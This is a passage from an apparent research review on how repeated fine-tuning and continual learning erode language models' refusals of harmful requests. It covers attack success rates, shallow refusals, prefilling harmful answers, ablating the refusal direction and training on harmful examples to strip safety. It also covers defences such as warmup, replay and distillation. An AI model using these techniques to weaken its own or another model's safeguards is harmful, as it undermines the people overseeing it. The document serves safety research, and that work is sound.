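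Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained each model on code alone, in a chain of three runs of about 1,667 examples each. The ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so successive runs can erode safety without a mixture of tasks. Each chain used 5,000 examples and 936 gradient steps in total, the same as one ordinary run on code, which had raised the ASR by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. Splitting the training into three runs therefore led to a larger rise on Mistral and made little difference on Llama. This is weak evidence, with only one seed per model, but it suggests that we should not assume each run does a fixed amount of damage.

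The size of the loss also varies a good deal between models. Google's Gemma-2-9B started with an ASR of 2.1% and ended between 5.8% and 15.4% across the six orders, with a mean of 8.5%. Its average rise of 6.4 points is less than a quarter of Llama's, although the two models are almost the same size. Nobody has published comparable chains for a model close to the size of today's leading systems.

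These chains made Llama more compliant in general. It refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in the difficult OR-Bench set before fine-tuning and 12.3% after the three tasks. Whether it also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones depends on which harmless requests are used. Sensitivity measures this ability as the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, with each rate converted to a z-score. If every answer not judged harmful counts as a refusal, sensitivity rises from 1.0 to 1.6 with the OR-Bench requests and falls from 3.2 to 2.2 with the XSTest requests. Llama seldom refused the XSTest requests even before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate on them had little room to fall.

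### The dispute over order

Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of fine-tuning on medicine, law and code, and the final safety scores ranged from 40.5 to 44.9. They conclude that the erosion is "an intrinsic property of unconstrained adaptation, not an artefact of ordering". In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the final attack success rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama, depending on the order. It was highest when science questions came last. With a second seed on Mistral, the chains ending in science questions again had the highest rates and those ending in code the lowest, though the gap between these two groups shrank from 13 points to 8.

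The order of the fine-tuning runs may well have a small effect, and Guo and colleagues somewhat overstate the case against one. They point out that scores vary less between the six orders than between random seeds. But each order's score is an average over five seeds, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 1.0 between orders, and the actual figure is 1.6. The two orders that end in medicine scored lowest, at 40.5 and 41.3, although the paper's text says that orders ending in code tend to do worst.

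The training recipe can't explain why one team found a small effect and the other a 32-point range, because both used nearly the same one: LoRA of rank 16 on the same parts of the network, the same learning rate and effective batch size, and three passes through 5,000 examples per task. The combined safety score explains some of the difference, since it shrinks any change in refusal to a third of its size. Even so, a 32-point range in refusal would appear as almost 11 points in the score, unless changes in truthfulness and bias offset it.

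The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation. Guo and colleagues' medical and legal tasks both involve answering professional questions in English. The other team's tasks were Python completion, German summaries and science questions, which differ in language, length and form, so training on the last task could change how the model answers more. The teams also used different models, one Llama 2 and the other Llama 3.

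A third study also found that the order of training had a large effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. With ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44.2% over the four stages, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points, which the team attributes mainly to differences between stages. They tried two other orders on this model but published no results for ordinary fine-tuning on the full data in those orders. When they trained on a random sample of the data, the ASR was 31.9% in the main order and 7.8% and 15.5% in the other two.

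School science questions might do so much harm at the end of a chain partly because their answers are short. Bach and colleagues ranked harmless examples by the size of the gradient each one produces, and found that training on the top fifth eroded safety most. The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging about 12 tokens, unlike the long replies a chat model tends to give. But short answers can't fully explain the harm, because the same science questions did little harm to Llama when they came first.

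The order of the data probably matters, and often a lot. Two of the three studies found large effects, and the third has more doubtful numbers. A model that learns from its users gets its data in whatever order they happen to supply it. Its refusals might weaken during a month of science homework and partly recover during a month of programming, so a test at the end of either month would misrepresent the trend.

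### From five runs to a hundred

Extending the curve from the five-domain experiment beyond five runs requires an assumption about how the losses continue. The simplest is that each run lowers the score by the same number of points. The score fell from 91.4 to 24.9 in five runs, an average of 13.3 points per run, and at that rate it would reach zero during the seventh run. Another natural assumption is that each run keeps the same share of the score. That share would be 77.1%, which would leave a score of 6.8 after ten runs and practically zero after a hundred.

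Neither assumption fits even the five runs that took place. Assuming a constant loss gives a score of 51.5 after the third run, but the measured score was 43.6. Assuming a constant share gives 70.5 after the first run, but the measured score was 78.3. Both errors are nearly eight points, while the standard error of each measured score is only about one point.

Whether the losses were accelerating depends partly on the scale. A score confined to between 0 and 100 tends to move fastest in the middle. A common correction is to convert it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of score ÷ (100 − score), which stretches out the two ends. On that scale the five losses are 1.08, 0.81, 0.73, 0.46 and 0.38, so each run did less damage than the one before. This is only a rough check, because the safety score is an average of three tests and not a true proportion, but it brings the result closer to the slowing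 pattern in the three-task chains.

The long-run outcome is also uncertain when the losses shrink from run to run. Llama's mean ASR rose by 17.4, 6.5 and then 3.8 points. If every further run added another 3.8 points, the ASR would reach 100% after 18 more runs. If each rise were instead 58% of the one before, the ratio between the third and second rises, the ASR would level off at about 39%. The three observed rises are compatible with both curves, and with one that turns down again. In the five-domain experiment, finance always came fourth and science fifth, so the smaller losses at the end could be due to those subjects rather than the number of runs.

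The learning rate probably matters as well. Both main studies used 0.0002. *DataRx* (2026), a study of single fine-tuning runs, found that this rate caused substantially more safety loss than one ten times smaller, in all three models it tested and on most tasks. The higher rate also usually gave better task accuracy, which gives developers a reason to choose it. A system with a lower learning rate might lose much less safety per run, but it might also go through thousands of runs, and no published chain of runs is long enough to show whether its total loss would be smaller.

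Even if the safety losses level off, the model could still be unsafe. A Llama model that settled at an ASR of 39% would answer harmful requests nearly seven times as often as the model that passed the original tests.

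## Why new training weakens refusal

No published series of fine-tuning runs is long enough to establish the long-run trend, so the forecast depends on why refusals weaken. Premise 3 is that they weaken because safety shares weights with other behaviour, rather than because of details engineers could change, such as the training settings or how developers taught models to refuse.

Researchers have offered three main explanations, and more than one could be true. Safety training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer, models may drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, or new training may displace a few internal directions that refusal depends on.

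### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusals tend to open in the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When they made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text in pretraining that people who write those words seldom go on to give the instructions. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its measured effect just by making a few opening words more likely.

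To test whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions token by token along harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so a safety-trained model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it much as the pretrained model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

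Ordinary safety training teaches a model little beyond how to open a refusal. People who write example answers don't explain half of a bomb recipe and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model soon refuses from the first word, so it rarely produces the half-finished harmful answers that training would penalise.

If refusal depends on a few tokens, a few gradient steps might undo it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The model's probabilities changed most at the start of the answer.

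Harmless data also weakened refusal early in training. On Samsum, a dataset of summarised chat conversations, the attack success rate (ASR) was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after the full run of more than 600 steps. On SQL Create Context, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

The team thinks refusal weakens because chat models learn to open harmless answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the examples in these datasets start directly with the summary or the query. This mismatch produces very large gradients on the first tokens, and the resulting changes also affect the openings of refusals. Gradient size is probably only part of the reason, because AdamW, the optimiser they used, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A large gradient on the opening tokens therefore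 affects the direction of the early steps more than their length.

To test the explanation, the team wrote a training rule that holds the opening of an answer in place. It multiplies the push that each training token exerts on the weights by

2 ÷ (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ = ln(original probability of the token ÷ current probability)

When fine-tuning starts, Δ is 0 and the multiplier is 1. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, Δ turns negative and the push weakens, and it weakens faster when β is larger. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was in the original model, its push is 2% of normal at β = 2 and 89% at β = 0.1.

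They also used warmup, a common setting that raises the learning rate gradually at the start of a run, here over ten steps. The table shows the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training with each combination. Before this training, the ASR was 1.5%.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Warmup only | Protected opening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
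| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context (queries) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

For harmful data, these results support the explanation, because protecting a handful of tokens prevented most of the damage and warmup alone prevented none. For harmless data, warmup alone removed nearly all of the loss of safety without lowering the model's scores on the new tasks. Protecting the opening without warmup did not reduce the loss for Samsum.

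This result counts against premise 3, because much of the safety loss from harmless data in this experiment came from starting the run too abruptly, which is easy to avoid with warmup. But warmup doesn't always prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues used 100 warmup steps in each run, and their undefended model still lost more than half of its safety score over three domains, though their learning rate was ten times as high as in this experiment.

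Developers can also make safety training less shallow. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on 256 harmful requests. Half of the time, the training text switched to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Afterwards, the model continued only 4.5% of harmful answers when the team supplied the first 40 tokens, down from 57.0%. It also withstood harmless fine-tuning better, with an attack success rate of 2.1% after ordinary training on Samsum and 3.8% after SQL Create Context. Fine-tuning on harmful data still raised the rate to 55.2%. The other half of the extra training used ordinary refusals, so some of the benefit may come from more safety training rather than from its depth.

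*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that the training method affects how far into an answer safety training works. Averaged over three models, a staged form of safety training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

A model whose refusals are shallow may still recognise harmful content. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examines the model's internal state at that point. The later the markers appear, the more clearly that state separates harmful from harmless content. So a model can continue a harmful answer while its internal state still registers the harm. Fine-tuning may damage the connection between this signal and the words of a refusal, rather than the signal itself.

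### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are "elastic": after safety training they tend to spring back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, so training on several datasets resembles compressing them together with limited capacity. A larger dataset claims more of that capacity. The team derives that, when a small new dataset disturbs the model, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

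size of dataset × worsening of fit ≈ the same constant for every dataset

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer one further. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, new training would worsen the fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, and assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution. But fine-tuning never revisits the pretraining text, and its gradient contains nothing that favours the older data, so the theorem is more of an analogy for sequential training than a proof about it.

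The team also ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. The loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later version was trained on the earlier one's answers, which they interpret as resistance to moving away from pretraining. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and some may only mean that the earlier versions gave more predictable answers.

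The other experiment more closely resembles safety erosion. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training began with better safety scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Each decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The same thing happened when the team replaced the safe and unsafe answers with positive and negative film reviews.

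These results are surprising, since one would expect more safety training to give more protection. But the second round of training always used data that opposed the first, so the results don't show that training on German summaries or Python code would have the same effect. A model trained on unsafe answers also learns to give them, whether or not anything pulls it back towards its pretrained behaviour. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 harmful examples took Llama-2-7B-Chat to 88.9%, compared with 68.6% for the pretrained model, so harmful data must do more than restore the old behaviour.

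If elasticity explains the damage from harmless data, the safety losses should shrink over successive runs and stop near the pretrained model's rate. The shrinking losses in Llama's three-task chains are compatible with this, but a ceiling of about 69% would still be high.

Elasticity matters for the forecast mainly because it might be worse in larger models. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones lost their trained behaviour faster at first. So did versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The trend is real, but the largest model they tested is the size at which most of the other experiments begin. The team leaves to future work how elasticity depends on the number of parameters. Today's leading models have had far more pretraining, but also far more safety training, and the experiments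 don't establish the combined effect.

### The refusal direction

The third explanation concerns what happens inside the model. As a model processes a request, each layer adds to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the list has 4,096 entries. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across those entries. To find the refusal direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and subtract the averages:

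r = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

They can then remove this direction from every state *x* while the model is running:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and x · r̂ measures how much of the pattern *x* contains. As Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recount, Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 with 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse. Few other findings about refusal extend to models as large as 72 billion parameters.

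Later researchers doubt that a single direction is enough to explain refusal. Some describe a cone, which contains every non-negative combination of a few basic directions. Others find several separate safety directions, or a representation spread more widely. In all these accounts, refusal still depends on a small part of the model's internal state, which new training might disturb by accident.

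*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) measures that disturbance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a cone with four basic directions. Its step-by-step figures seem to come from training on ten harmful examples. The paper defines alignment as the cosine between the model's state on harmful requests and the part of that state inside the original refusal region. Strength is the size of that part relative to its starting value. Drift compares the original region with one estimated again after training, with 0 for complete overlap and 1 for none. Interference is the length of the part of an update inside the region, divided by the length of the whole update.

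| Training steps | Alignment | Strength | Drift | Interference | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |
| 1,000, with the region protected | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 12% |

A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would have an interference of about √(4 ÷ 4,096) = 0.03 with four chosen directions, so even the first updates affected the refusal region four times as much as expected by chance. The model's state on harmful requests also became lopsided, with the largest of the four components growing from 31% to 53% of the total. Asif and Amiri think this makes refusal more brittle.

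All these quantities change steadily during training, so their agreement with the ASR is weak evidence of cause. The run protected with RefusalGuard is better evidence. RefusalGuard penalises changes inside the refusal region but not changes in other directions. A moderate penalty held the ASR to 12% and lowered the average task score only from 0.781 to 0.772.

RefusalGuard also worked when the training data was harmless. After ordinary LoRA training on maths, medical questions or general instructions, the model gave harmful answers to 35% to 37% of the requests in the AdvBench test set. With RefusalGuard, it did so for 3.5% to 4.8% of them, and its accuracy on the new task was about two points lower.

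There are reasons for caution about these figures. Asif and Amiri vary the strength of the penalty, the layer and the size of the protected region, but they don't try protecting four random directions instead, which would show whether the choice of region matters. In several of their tables the exact-match score is higher than accuracy, although they define exact match as the stricter measure. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same maths problems with hardly any loss of safety, so learning maths doesn't necessarily lead to the 36% figure.

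### Evidence against a simple geometric account

The simplest version of this explanation is that training weakens refusal by rotating the refusal direction, so a method that keeps the direction in place will keep the model safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by tracking the direction through their three-task chains. They compared plain fine-tuning with two methods that used 500 additional examples. Replay trained the model on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. Distillation used the same examples but trained the model to match the original model's outputs on them.

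The cosine in the table compares the refusal direction at the end of the chain with the original one. It is 1 if the direction has not moved. The figures are averages over three orderings of the tasks.

| Training method | Mistral-7B: cosine | Mistral-7B: ASR | Llama-3-8B: cosine | Llama-3-8B: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
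| Replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Replay and distillation | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

On Mistral, replay and plain fine-tuning rotated the direction by almost the same amount, about 44 and 43 degrees. One left a model that answered 1.0% of harmful requests and the other a model that answered 69.6%. Distillation moved the direction by only 13 degrees, but the ASR stayed near its original 52.1%. On Llama, too, replay moved the direction furthest and gave the lowest ASR. So the amount of rotation doesn't reveal whether a model has become safer or less safe. (The low rates under replay had a price, since both models refused more harmless requests as well.)

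Replay may have built refusals that work differently. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each model's current refusal direction and measured how many refusals it lost. The original Llama lost 69%, the model trained with distillation lost 71%, and the model trained with replay lost only 6%. Something else was producing nearly all of the replay model's refusals, perhaps a different direction or the same kind of direction in a different layer. The test used only 60 requests and one layer per model, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

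A weaker version of the geometric account still holds. When distillation kept the refusal direction in place, behaviour stayed close to the original, which was good for Llama and bad for Mistral. If the direction rotates, the old mechanism has changed, and the training data determine what replaces it. Plain fine-tuning on harmless tasks includes no examples of refusal, so it does not restore the refusal behaviour it damages.

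Even plain fine-tuning left much of the mechanism in Llama intact. The model's refusals on the 60 requests fell from 97% to 64%, but removing the direction still eliminated 65% of those that remained. The direction still caused refusals when it was active, but fewer requests seem to have activated it strongly enough. This matches the falling strength in Asif and Amiri's measurements, and it matters for anyone monitoring a changing model through its refusal direction alone.

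### When erosion speeds up

A standard approximation from calculus helps to explain why the same update can do almost no harm to one model and serious harm to another. Let L be the safety loss, for instance the average loss on correct refusals of a set of harmful requests. Let *w* be the model's weights and *d* the change that an update makes to them. Then for small changes

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

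*g* is the gradient of the safety loss, and the dot again means multiplying weight by weight and adding up the products. The Hessian, *H*, is a square table with a row and a column for every weight, and its entries give the curvature, or how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. dᵀ is *d* written as a row. dᵀHd is a single number, the sum over every pair of weights of their two changes multiplied together and by the pair's entry in *H*.

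Suppose safety training has brought the model to a minimum of the safety loss. All the slopes are then zero, so g·d disappears and only the curvature term remains. With a single weight and a curvature of 2, a move of *d* costs ½ × 2 × d² = d². Now take steps of 0.1:

- One step costs 0.1² = 0.01.
- Ten steps the same way cover a distance of 1.0 and cost 1.0, a hundred times as much as one step.
- Ten steps of random sign cost 0.1 on average, because the average squared distance grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

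When the steps all go in the same direction, the tenth alone adds 0.19 to the damage, nineteen times as much as the first. Erosion therefore speeds up if updates keep pushing the weights in the same harmful direction, and proceeds at a steady average rate if the updates are unrelated. A first run that looks harmless is poor evidence about the tenth. This acceleration could explain why training on science questions did little damage to a fresh Llama model and much more to one that had already trained on something else.

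A real model has billions of weights, and the safety loss is probably flat in most directions. Guo and colleagues looked for the directions in which it curves among the LoRA weights. They computed the gradient for each of 500 safety examples and combined these into a Fisher information matrix, a common stand-in for *H*. In each layer, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the variation. The LoRA weights they analysed most closely have 131,072 dimensions per layer, so a random update would put only about 0.006% of its squared length into eight of them. Random drift would therefore hardly affect refusals, and serious damage requires updates that move along the sensitive directions much more than chance would produce.

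Ordinary task training apparently moves a model's weights in safety-sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues removed the part of each task gradient that lay in those directions, and the safety score after three domains was 79.6, compared with 43.6 for plain LoRA. Keeping each task's updates out of the directions used by earlier tasks, without regard to safety, gave only 48.7. This suggests that it matters which directions are restricted, not just that movement is restricted, though some of the team's scores are hard to reconcile with one another.

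The approximation leaves out several things:

- Developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe, so the finished model is a compromise and probably not at an exact minimum of the safety loss. The slope term then matters from the first step. It can have either sign, and an unrelated update might even make the model safer. Llama's largest loss came in its first run, which fits this case better than the example with one weight.
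- If each dataset always moved the weights by the same amount, the final loss would be the same in every order, because addition doesn't depend on order. The final ASR in the three-task chains did depend on it. The change a dataset produces must vary with the model's starting point, or the moves must be too large for the approximation.
- Refusals can fail abruptly while the loss rises smoothly. Take a model that always chooses its likeliest opening. If the probability of "I cannot" falls from 99% to 60%, the loss on that opening rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the model still refuses. A further fall to 40% could turn the refusal into an answer.

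### Whether the causes apply to every learner

Shallow safety training results from how developers have taught models to refuse, and better training can reduce it. Its effect also depends on the new training data. Datasets that start answers in an unfamiliar way produce large gradients on the opening tokens, whereas a model's own answers would produce small ones. Shallow safety training gives little support to Premise 3, although it probably accounts for much of the damage in the early experiments with Llama-2.

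If elasticity works as Ji and colleagues describe, it would apply more widely, because every large model is trained on far more pretraining data than safety data. Developers could reduce the imbalance by removing harmful material from the pretraining data, which the team considers effective but expensive. The direct evidence so far comes from small models and from training on data chosen to oppose the safety training.

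The overlap between new learning and refusal is the explanation most likely to apply generally, and it doesn't require changes to the original weights. In the table of measurements from Asif and Amiri, training froze all the model's weights and learned small edits to its internal state, and the attack success rate (ASR) still rose to 41%. Keeping new learning in separate parameters doesn't isolate safety if those parameters act through the same internal state. Reinforcement learning, full fine-tuning and LoRA would all have this problem, since an update rule based only on success at the new task does nothing to avoid the directions that refusal depends on.

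But exposure doesn't make damage inevitable. With distillation, Llama trained on the same three tasks, updated the same kind of LoRA weights and learned the tasks about as well as with plain fine-tuning. Its ASR ended at 4.9%, slightly below where it began. So Premise 3 is too strong if it means that any useful change to shared weights erodes safety. It is plausible for models whose training does nothing to preserve refusals, at least at 7 to 9 billion parameters, where researchers have done most of this work.

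## Forms continual learning could take, and which of them the forecast covers

Premise 4 is that the cause of safety erosion will still be present in the methods developers use to update deployed models. Whether this holds depends on which kind of continual learning they build, because some kinds don't change the model's weights.

Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts from 2026, use a broad definition: an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. They treat quality as a separate matter. A good continual learner updates constantly, learns efficiently and doesn't forget what it could already do. The forecast from fine-tuning needs a narrower definition, in which the lasting change is a change to the weights. That is also the older meaning of the term. *Continual Learning in Transition*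 (2026) describes the classical case as updating a model's parameters after training, and treats the place where new abilities accumulate as one of three ways in which current methods differ. (The others are when the learning happens and what drives it.)

Five cases show where the boundaries lie.

An agent that keeps a notes file and rereads it before each task is a continual learner only in the broad sense. Its notes come from use and persist between tasks, but its weights do not change. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming" that helps the model Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes. Anthropic lists this work under context engineering, which means choosing the text a model receives.

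A very long context is a borderline case. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and a large enough window could hold months of work. But the model would lose everything it learned during the session when the session ended. Subramani and colleagues accept this as a weak form of continual learning if the session lasts as long as the lessons are useful.

A LoRA adapter that the operator retrains every night on the day's conversations meets even the narrow definition. The weights stay fixed during the day, but the deployed system keeps changing because of how people use it.

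A new model version every month is harder to classify. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic collects successful sessions from Claude Code and adds them to the training of its next monthly model. The essay doesn't count this as continual learning, which fits the definition because each released model stays fixed while people use it. But if the month shrank to a few hours, the process would look much like Cursor's five-hour loop, and no particular interval separates the two kinds of system. Each version's starting point matters more for safety. If the developer returns to the same pretrained model every month, adds the new data and repeats the safety training last, damage from earlier months can't accumulate. If the developer instead trains last month's release on the new data alone, the process is sequential fine-tuning.

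Finally, some models change their weights during a conversation. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents a design that updates its core memory while it is running. Such a system is a continual learner only if the operator keeps those changes after the conversation ends, in which case it has no natural pause for testing.

### What can change, and how

Subramani and colleagues list five parts of an agent that can receive lasting updates: the weights, the context window, memory banks, the scaffold and the tools. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that controls when it runs and what happens to its output. In one of their examples, a coding agent called SICA raised its score on a test of software repairs from 17% to 53% by editing only its own scaffold.

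Memory banks can store vectors instead of text. A method called Cartridges compresses a set of documents into vectors that the model's attention layers use directly, as if the documents were in the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, but a person can't read the memory.

The series also draws three distinctions between kinds of update, all of them matters of degree:

- Updates are unbounded if they can carry an agent arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined, and bounded if they can't.
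- Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and inscrutable if they can't. Text is usually more legible than weights, though a model could write notes so compressed that nobody else understands them.
- Memories can belong to a single copy of the agent or to many copies at once.

Subramani and colleagues consider the risks much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable, and more severe still when many copies of a model share them. For safety erosion, sharing has mixed effects. A damaged update to shared weights reaches every user, whereas a separate adapter for each customer confines the damage to that customer but leaves the operator with thousands of models to test.

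A bound also has to measure the right thing. Suppose the operator limits the length of the total change in the weights to *R*. If the model sits at a minimum of its safety loss, the curvature approximation puts the worst damage at about

½ × λ × R²

where λ is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. Since only a few directions seem to be sensitive, a limit tight enough to rule out the harmful changes could block a good deal of useful learning. Limiting the change in the model's answers to harmful requests would be more direct, but the operator would have to keep measuring those answers.

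### The sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Google Research announced in October 2026. The method builds on the same group's *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which describes a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. In an ordinary language model, the attention layers adapt to every new token but retain nothing after the text ends, while the blocks that store long-term knowledge never change after training. The new design replaces this arrangement with a chain of blocks that update at different rates.

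Suppose a fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slower block after it every 10,000. While awake, the model takes in new data. Each time the fast block is due for an update, the model stops taking input and "sleeps":

1. The program computes the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It gives the slower block a small set of extra weights, as in LoRA.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it was before the update. The student has the fast block's new weights and the slower block's extra ones. Training changes only the extra weights, until the student behaves like the teacher.
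4. The program applies the fast block's update, clears out any extra weights that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps, and keeps the new ones in the slower block.

The slower block learns to reproduce something before the fast block overwrites it. This happens ten times before the slower block's own update is due.

Step 3 is a form of distillation. The student writes answers, and training adjusts the extra weights to maximise

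(1 − α) × reward − α × divergence

The divergence is the gap between the two versions' token probabilities on the student's answers, and α sets how much it counts. For the reward, the student completes passages that the teacher wrote. One part of the reward is 1 if a separate model judges the meaning to be the same and 0 otherwise. The other part is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Two edits in ten tokens would earn 0.8. (If the edits exceed a set limit, this part is 0.)

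The team calls the next stage dreaming, a term Anthropic also uses, but this kind of dreaming trains the model. The model writes several practice texts about what it has recently learned, and mixes in unrelated knowledge by activating a randomly chosen part of the network. The program keeps the texts with the highest gradient-based scores, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a test task, the text that trained it gets a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write useful practice texts.

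The method helps models of up to 8 billion parameters learn. After training on 200 passages, a model correctly answered 46.2% of questions about them without seeing the passages again, up from 31.9% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 32.0%, and the method without dreaming reached 36.2%. On a competition maths test, Qwen3-8B improved from 73.8% to 79.2%.

None of the main experiments measures refusals, and the sleep framework could plausibly preserve or weaken them. Unlike plain fine-tuning, it is designed to preserve existing behaviour at every sleep. Distillation kept Llama's refusals intact in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, but there the teacher was always the original model, and the examples included harmful requests. In the sleep framework, the teacher is the latest version, and the model generates its own practice material, which may contain few harmful requests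 unless someone adds them. Small copying errors could then build up. To take an invented figure, if each sleep preserved 99.9% of the remaining refusals, 37% would be left after 1,000 sleeps.

Dreaming may also erode safety through its choice of practice texts. Bach and colleagues found that harmless examples with large gradients eroded safety most, and dreaming appears to favour such texts. But the model writes its dreams itself, so even the most surprising ones may produce smaller gradients than text from elsewhere.

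### Self-distillation and online reinforcement learning

Two other families of methods need no new architecture. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a question and a worked demonstration, while the student's contains only the question. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to answer as it would with the demonstration in its prompt. Because the targets are the model's own probabilities, they tend to differ less from its existing behaviour than a human-written answer would.

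Online reinforcement learning lets the model try a task and then rewards success. A common version, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer with the group:

advantage = reward of this answer − average reward of the group

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, though many versions also divide these values by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. This is on-policy training because the model learns from outputs it has just produced. A penalty for moving too far from a reference model discourages change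 in general, but rewarding correct answers does not specifically protect refusals.

### Eight update methods compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, compared eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B. Two rewrite text. GEPA evolves the instructions at the start of the model's input, and ACE maintains a list of written lessons. Four others, including SDFT, GRPO and plain fine-tuning, change all the weights. The remaining two are Cartridges and in-place test-time training, which adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

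The team first trained the model on three unrelated subjects in turn, with 500 examples each of software tool use, financial questions and biology questions. GEPA improved the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology training. Only SDFT ended with all three scores at least as high as before training.

SDFT did much worse at updating facts. The team trained the model on facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, then tested it on both those facts and facts that had not changed. Scores run from 0 to 1. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 after the first update to 0.15 after the third. GEPA learned the changed facts best, scoring 0.24, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned changed facts without a similar loss on unchanged ones, but its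 average gain was only 1.6 points.

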